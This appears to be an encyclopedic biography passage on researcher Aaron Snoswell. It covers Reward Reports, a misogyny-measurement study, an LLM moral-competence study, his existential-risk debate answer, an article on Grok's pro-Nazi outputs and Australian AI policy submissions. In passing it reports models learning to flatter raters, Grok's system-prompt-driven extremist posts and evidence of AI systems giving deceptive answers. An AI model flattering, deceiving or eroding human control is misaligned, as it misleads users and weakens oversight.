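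Suppose the staff assume in their first report that a thumbs-up means the answer was accurate. Three months later, they find that users also reward flattery, so they reduce the weight on ratings and add a check for accuracy. A new model card would give the new model's scores, while the changelog would record that the original assumption was wrong, how the staff found out, and what they changed. The next team to consider training on ratings could learn from the mistake.

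The paper's main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. The first version of the paper came out in April, so the team must have added the example in revision. BlenderBot 3 suits the framework because it involves all the kinds of feedback. It had a language model with 175 billion parameters and an interface where users could flag bad replies for use in later updates, and Meta planned to release its performance data to other researchers.

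The team worked with BlenderBot 3's designers to turn the existing documentation into a Reward Report. This raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead the designers to take it offline, and who could veto its public operation. The other examples cover the game-playing system MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens, and a hypothetical use of autonomous vehicles to manage merging traffic.

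These examples show that people can fill in the template for very different systems, but not that reports change what designers do or that a company would keep one up to date. A test would require following teams with and without Reward Reports over several updates and comparing how soon they noticed harmful effects and how they responded.

The proposal also depends heavily on the people it is supposed to hold to account. Gilbert and colleagues write that "the onus is on designers to sustain documentation over time". Gilbert and colleagues' white paper presents the reports partly as a way to make design choices contestable in court. If Tesla's changelog recorded that glare reduced detection and that the company had postponed a fix, the injured pedestrian would have much of her negligence case. A company that expected lawsuits would therefore have a reason to write as little as possible.

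Making reports compulsory would reduce this problem, and the white paper recommends doing so as part of external oversight in safety-critical domains. Under the research paper's template, an outside group with the power to demand an audit can trigger an update. But a regulator would still have to judge whether a vague entry was due to evasion or lack of knowledge.

There are few signs that the format caught on. At a workshop at Brown University in June 2022, the team invited practitioners to draft their own reports. The Reward Reports website links to a template and a contributor guide, but it still describes the February 2022 white paper as recent and advertises for interns.

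Co-authors Lambert, Gilbert and Zick went on to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model using a reward learned from people's judgements. Their 2023 paper, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, examined the reward models at the centre of the method. Lambert also cites the white paper in the chapter on preferences in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; in print July 2026). He cites it for the point that a reward model can miss influences on people's judgements, such as preferences that shift as they label many examples in a row. The citation draws on the white paper's analysis rather than its proposal for documentation. In the same chapter, Lambert remarks that writing on RLHF seldom mentions IRL, although the two are closely related.

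AI companies now publish system cards with their major models, and these overlap with Reward Reports. A typical card describes tests before release and known failures, which covers much of a Reward Report's evaluation section and part of its section on intent. It usually contains much less about how the company built and weighted the reward. Companies also tend to publish a new card with each new model, rather than an entry explaining which of the previous card's assumptions proved wrong.

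## Language models, public argument and his present role, 2023 to 2026

After Reward Reports, Snoswell turned to large language models (LLMs), especially how to measure problems in their output. His QUT staff biography describes work on reducing toxicity in these models, particularly sexism and misogyny. A later project examined whether LLMs can identify what matters morally in a situation.

### Misogyny and the toxicity score

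Developers often check generated text with a toxicity classifier, a program that scores how rude or hateful a passage is. In December 2023, Snoswell and his co-authors presented an extended abstract at a workshop in Singapore, arguing that these scores are a poor guide to misogyny. They took posts from two "incel" (involuntary celibate) communities on Reddit that differed mainly in how misogynistic they were, fine-tuned (further trained) a separate language model on each community's posts, and compared the models' output.

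Since one community was known to be more misogynistic, a good measure should have distinguished between the two models. An open-source toxicity classifier showed no meaningful difference between them, but a list of misogynistic terms compiled by feminist experts did show one.

Suppose, for example, that two models each write 1,000 posts, and 200 of each model's posts contain swearing. A classifier that reacts mainly to swearing will flag about 200 posts from each. If 80 of one model's posts and 10 of the other's use words that demean women, the classifier will miss that difference, but a count of those words will show it.

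The team called these findings preliminary, and word lists also have weaknesses. A list would miss "women can't be trusted to choose a partner", which contains no slur, and would count a post that quotes a slur to object to it. It may also work better on incel forums, which have their own slang, than on contemptuous text from an ordinary chatbot, which uses everyday words.

*The Radicalization Pipeline* (2026), a paper on predicting online misogyny, cites the general toxicity scorer Perspective API and HateBERT, a language model retrained to detect abusive English. It also cites a lexicon made for studying radicalisation in incel communities.

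### Moral competence

Snoswell's affiliation with the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab at the Australian National University led to a larger study, *Discerning What Matters* (2025), which tested how well LLMs reason about moral problems. Daniel Kilov, Caroline Hendy, Secil Yanik Guyot, Snoswell and Seth Lazar wrote the paper. OpenAI paid for part of the work through a grant, and the Australian Research Council and the Templeton World Charity Foundation also funded it.

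The five thought existing tests were too easy. Many check whether a model predicts the verdict most people would give, but such a model could reproduce people's mistakes, just as one that perfectly predicted their answers to maths questions would. Few check whether a model notices that it needs more information. The scenarios also usually make the moral problem easy to spot, because their writers have left out irrelevant details and used words such as "steal" or "lie".

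In an invented example, a typical test might read, "Tom steals from the office charity tin. Should Priya report him?" A less tidy version would describe an office move, a broken printer and Tom's new headphones, and mention in passing that the tin felt lighter on Tuesday than on Monday. The reader would have to notice the tin and realise that nobody has established who took the money.

Kilov and colleagues asked each model to identify the morally relevant features of a scenario, give them weights adding up to 100, explain why each one matters, reach an overall judgement, and list what further information would help. They also asked people recruited online the same questions. Other members of the public then saw pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five dimensions.

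In the first experiment, 590 judges compared answers from six models with answers from lay people on 12 scenarios from published research. For the second, the team took stories from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant details with irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional moral philosophers and recruited 586 new judges. The table lists the dimensions on which each respondent's answers differed significantly from the lay answers.

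| Respondent | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Better on features, weights, reasons and missing information | No difference |
| OpenAI o1 | Better on features and weights | No difference |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Better on features and weights | Worse on features and weights |
| DeepSeek V3 | Better on features and missing information | Worse on features |
| Llama 3.3 | Better on judgement and missing information | No difference |
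| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Better on missing information | Worse on features and weights, better on missing information |
| Philosophers | Not tested | No difference |

Most of the change was the loss of the models' advantage over lay people, though the abstract calls it "a striking reversal". On the published scenarios, the models did better than lay people in 13 of 30 comparisons (six models on five dimensions) and never did worse. On the new scenarios, they did worse in five, better in one, and about the same in 24.

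The differences were also modest. The team used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each respondent a skill score β and estimates the chance that A's answer beats B's as

exp(β_A) / (exp(β_A) + exp(β_B)).

Lay people have a score of 0. GPT-4o scored 0.33 at identifying relevant features on the published scenarios, so judges would prefer its answer to a lay person's about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score on the new scenarios, −0.35, but judges would still prefer its answer 41% of the time.

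For each scenario, the researchers collected several lay answers and kept the best, but they entered only the first answer from each model. This makes the models' early success more impressive and their later shortfall less significant. It also complicates the surprising result for philosophers, whom the team had expected to do better than lay people. The 22 lay respondents answered three scenarios each, so the researchers could choose from about five lay answers per scenario, but they had only three from philosophers.

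Another possibility is that the judges couldn't recognise philosophical skill. On average, 73% of them sided with the majority in the second experiment, but eight people choosing at random would average 64%. The misogyny study had rejected a toxicity classifier because it failed to separate two communities known to differ. If philosophers reason better about moral problems, the judges similarly failed to separate two groups that differ.

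It is also unclear how much of the models' decline came from the irrelevant details. The published scenarios might have been in the models' training data, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, while the new ones were not. Most judges in the first experiment lived in the United States or Canada, while most in the second lived in Britain. GPT-4o had rewritten the new scenarios, which could have made them easier for it. A cleaner experiment would have the same judges assess answers to the same unpublished story with and without the irrelevant details.

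All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the rankings are mainly of historical interest. Later researchers have paid more attention to the method. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) groups it with other attempts to assess the reasons behind an answer as well as its acceptability, and proposes a measure based on the structure of a model's values, with no human baseline. That would avoid deciding whose answers count as good, but a model's values could be perfectly consistent and still be bad.

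The term is also disputed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the ability to evaluate moral considerations from a stronger kind of competence that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others. According to the paper, current LLMs lack this stronger competence. The five tasks in the 2025 study measure only the weaker ability. That may be enough for an adviser that helps people think through everyday dilemmas, which was the use the team had in mind. An agent that acts on its own also has to follow its judgement, which a questionnaire can't test.

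### Whether AI is an existential risk

In October 2025, five Australian experts separately answered the question *Does AI pose an existential risk?* for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025). Three of them, including Snoswell, said no, and two said yes.

As part of his case, he called current systems "stochastic parrots", a label for programs that imitate patterns in language without understanding it. He said that mounting evidence showed that they were brittle and incompatible with reasoned thought, and that recent gains were incremental and unsustainable. He acknowledged that a different kind of technology could change his assessment.

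Snoswell's view in October 2025 that the language-model approach was close to its limits was a strong claim even at the time. In May 2025, he and Kevin Witzenberger, a colleague at the GenAI Lab, had led a discussion for QUT staff. According to the lab's summary, *Aaron and Kevin lead a discussion at QUT on Generative AI*, the models had become better at reasoning, could spot and correct their own mistakes, and could work independently for minutes to hours. Language models have improved rapidly since October 2025, which counts against his view.

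He also argued that, whatever the models can do, all AI risks come from human choices about how to build and use the technology ("Existential risks aren't lurking in the code"). Better leaders, institutions and oversight therefore matter more, in his view, than speculation about superintelligence.

Snoswell and Niusha Shafiabady, of the Australian Catholic University, disagreed mainly about where the technology was going. Shafiabady answered "yes" because leading models were rapidly gaining general-purpose abilities, which she thought would make large-scale misuse more likely and could erode human control. She cited surveys in which machine learning researchers' median estimate of the probability of an extinction-level outcome this century was about 5%. She wanted enforceable limits, testing before release and independent evaluation.

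Seyedali Mirjalili of Torrens University Australia gave the other "yes", but his view was closer to Snoswell's than their headline answers suggest. He too worried more about what people would do with AI than about a machine takeover, and named military use and mass surveillance as the clearest dangers. But he counted a catastrophe that people cause with AI as an existential risk from AI.

Snoswell's argument has a gap, because tracing a risk to human decisions helps identify who should reduce it but doesn't show that the risk is small. People also decide whether to build and launch nuclear weapons, and those weapons are still dangerous. To justify a "no", he needs either the claim about the technology's limits or a reason to expect that people will choose well.

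### Grok and other articles

Snoswell wrote on his own about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after it called itself "MechaHitler" and posted pro-Nazi remarks in July 2025. Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, used the episode to explain four ways in which developers shape a chatbot:

| Stage | How it works | Snoswell's example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Developers choose and weight the text a model learns from | OpenAI showed GPT-3 Wikipedia up to six times more than other datasets |
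| Fine-tuning | People or AI systems rate answers against written guidelines | xAI told its human tutors to look for "woke ideology" |
| System prompt | The model receives standing instructions before each conversation | xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased |
| Guardrails | Filters block certain requests or answers | DeepSeek censors discussion of Tiananmen Square |

He thought two of the published instructions were probably important causes of the incident: the one about media bias, and another telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. He inferred this from the wording, and someone with access to the model could test it by asking the same questions with and without the instructions.

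Snoswell argued that every major AI system reflects its maker's outlook, citing the caution of Microsoft's Copilot and the emphasis on safety in Anthropic's Claude. Musk's public statements make his influence on Grok easy to see, but Musk also claims that Grok seeks the truth without bias. Snoswell's larger complaint was about this combination, which he called both more honest and more deceptive than what competitors do.

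He gave xAI credit for publishing Grok's system prompts, which it was updating daily when he wrote. Outsiders can see from the published prompts that an instruction has changed, though they may still have to guess why. Reward Reports had aimed to fill the same gap by recording the reasons for each change.

His other articles for The Conversation covered narrower problems. In 2024 he wrote about "model collapse", the possibility that models will get worse as they train on text that earlier models produced. With Witzenberger and the doctoral student Rayane El Masri, he traced "vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase that appears in scientific papers but has no scientific meaning, to a glitch in AI training data. The phrase probably arose when someone scanned a 1950s article and the software ran two columns together. The three call such errors "digital fossils", because models can go on repeating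 a mistake once it is in the training data.

Snoswell co-wrote a June 2025 article explaining where chatbots get the advice they give to people who use them as therapists. According to the QUT GenAI Lab's summary, these conversations can feel helpful but don't replace professional care.

### Submissions on Australian AI law

Snoswell's contributions to policy are harder to separate from those of his colleagues. In May 2024 he was one of 16 contributors to the *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, which the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall led for the ADM+S centre. Weatherall, Angus and colleagues (2024) warn readers not to assume that every contributor supports every point.

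They argued that lawsuits after the event were not enough, because AI can do harm faster and on a larger scale than before, and that developers and users of AI should also have to reduce risks in advance and keep monitoring them. They suggested that when nobody can explain a particular error, courts might look for fault in choices about design, documentation, risk management or marketing. Fraser, who also contributed to this work, had reasoned similarly about self-driving cars with Snoswell and Simcock in 2022.

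The submission expresses more caution about advanced models than Snoswell's later answer on existential risk. It mentions abilities that surprised experts and evidence that some systems had given people deceptive answers. It also raises the question of how people can control systems that carry out long chains of tasks on their own.

In September 2024, the government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Companies and public bodies that develop or use such systems would have duties such as testing, risk management and transparency. The consultation closed on 4 October, according to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024). Weatherall and two other members of the centre sat on the expert group that led the proposal's development.

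The Analysis & Policy Observatory, an online policy library, lists two responses under Snoswell's name, although neither document's own entry includes him among the authors. They recommended different starting points:

- **The ADM+S response** asked for an AI Act covering the whole economy. Angus, Bailo and colleagues, in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, wanted the Act to set out the basic duties and leave the details to binding rules that the government could update without new legislation. A central AI body would keep the system current. They also saw a case for stricter standards in the public sector, with no delay.
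- **The QUT response** preferred to begin by amending existing laws, with mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses. Reddy, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Response to proposals paper on introducing mandatory guardrails for AI*, doubted that preventive rules alone could deal with problems such as discrimination, surveillance and the loss of control over cultural data.

Since he is linked to both, they don't reveal which approach he prefers.

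The proposal has not become law. In an August 2025 update to *Australian Government Wants Responses on Proposals for Mandatory AI Guardrails*, Werner (2024) described it as still in the policy design phase. The government's National AI Plan, released that December, relied mainly on existing laws. In April 2026, *Australian Mandatory AI Guardrails Framework (DISR, enactment pending)*, a page on the anonymous reference site Bank Wiki, still listed the guardrails as not enacted. In *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*, Brookes (2026) reported in October that a joint parliamentary committee on AI was taking evidence and had already questioned US AI executives.

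### Current work

Snoswell is a senior research fellow at the GenAI Lab, which brings together technical researchers and specialists in the humanities and social sciences. He also co-leads the Responsible Data Science and AI programme at QUT's Centre for Data Science. His ADM+S profile lists research on companion chatbots and "virtual influencers", and a technical role in two ADM+S projects, one of which uses synthetic data to evaluate systems that select and rank cultural works.

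In November 2024, Snoswell, Michelle Riedlinger and Jean Burgess won Australian Research Council funding for a project, led by Riedlinger, to study how generative AI is changing academic writing and publishing.

He also teaches the public how language models work. At a summer school in early 2025, he ran a role-playing workshop in which students acted out the parts of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most LLMs. The GenAI Arcade, an interactive website from the lab, lets people explore how generative AI works and what it can and can't do.

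Snoswell presented the Arcade at the Next Generation Responsible AI Symposium in Adelaide in December 2025 and won the award for best presentation, according to ADM+S's *Making AI work visible with the GenAI Arcade* (2025). William He, Burgess and Witzenberger were his co-authors. The award was for the talk, and a study of users would be needed to show whether the site improves people's understanding.

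He also supervises research students. One master's project, with Sandeep Reddy, the lead author of QUT's guardrails response, examines what other branches of medicine can learn about adopting AI from radiology's experience. He is also principal supervisor of a PhD titled "Compassionate AI: A Care Ethics Approach to Value Alignment in Generative AI". Care ethics is a school of moral philosophy that starts from relationships and the needs of particular people and gives less weight to general rules. For a chatbot, this could mean considering what a lonely user needs from the people around them, even if the user would rate another hour of conversation highly.
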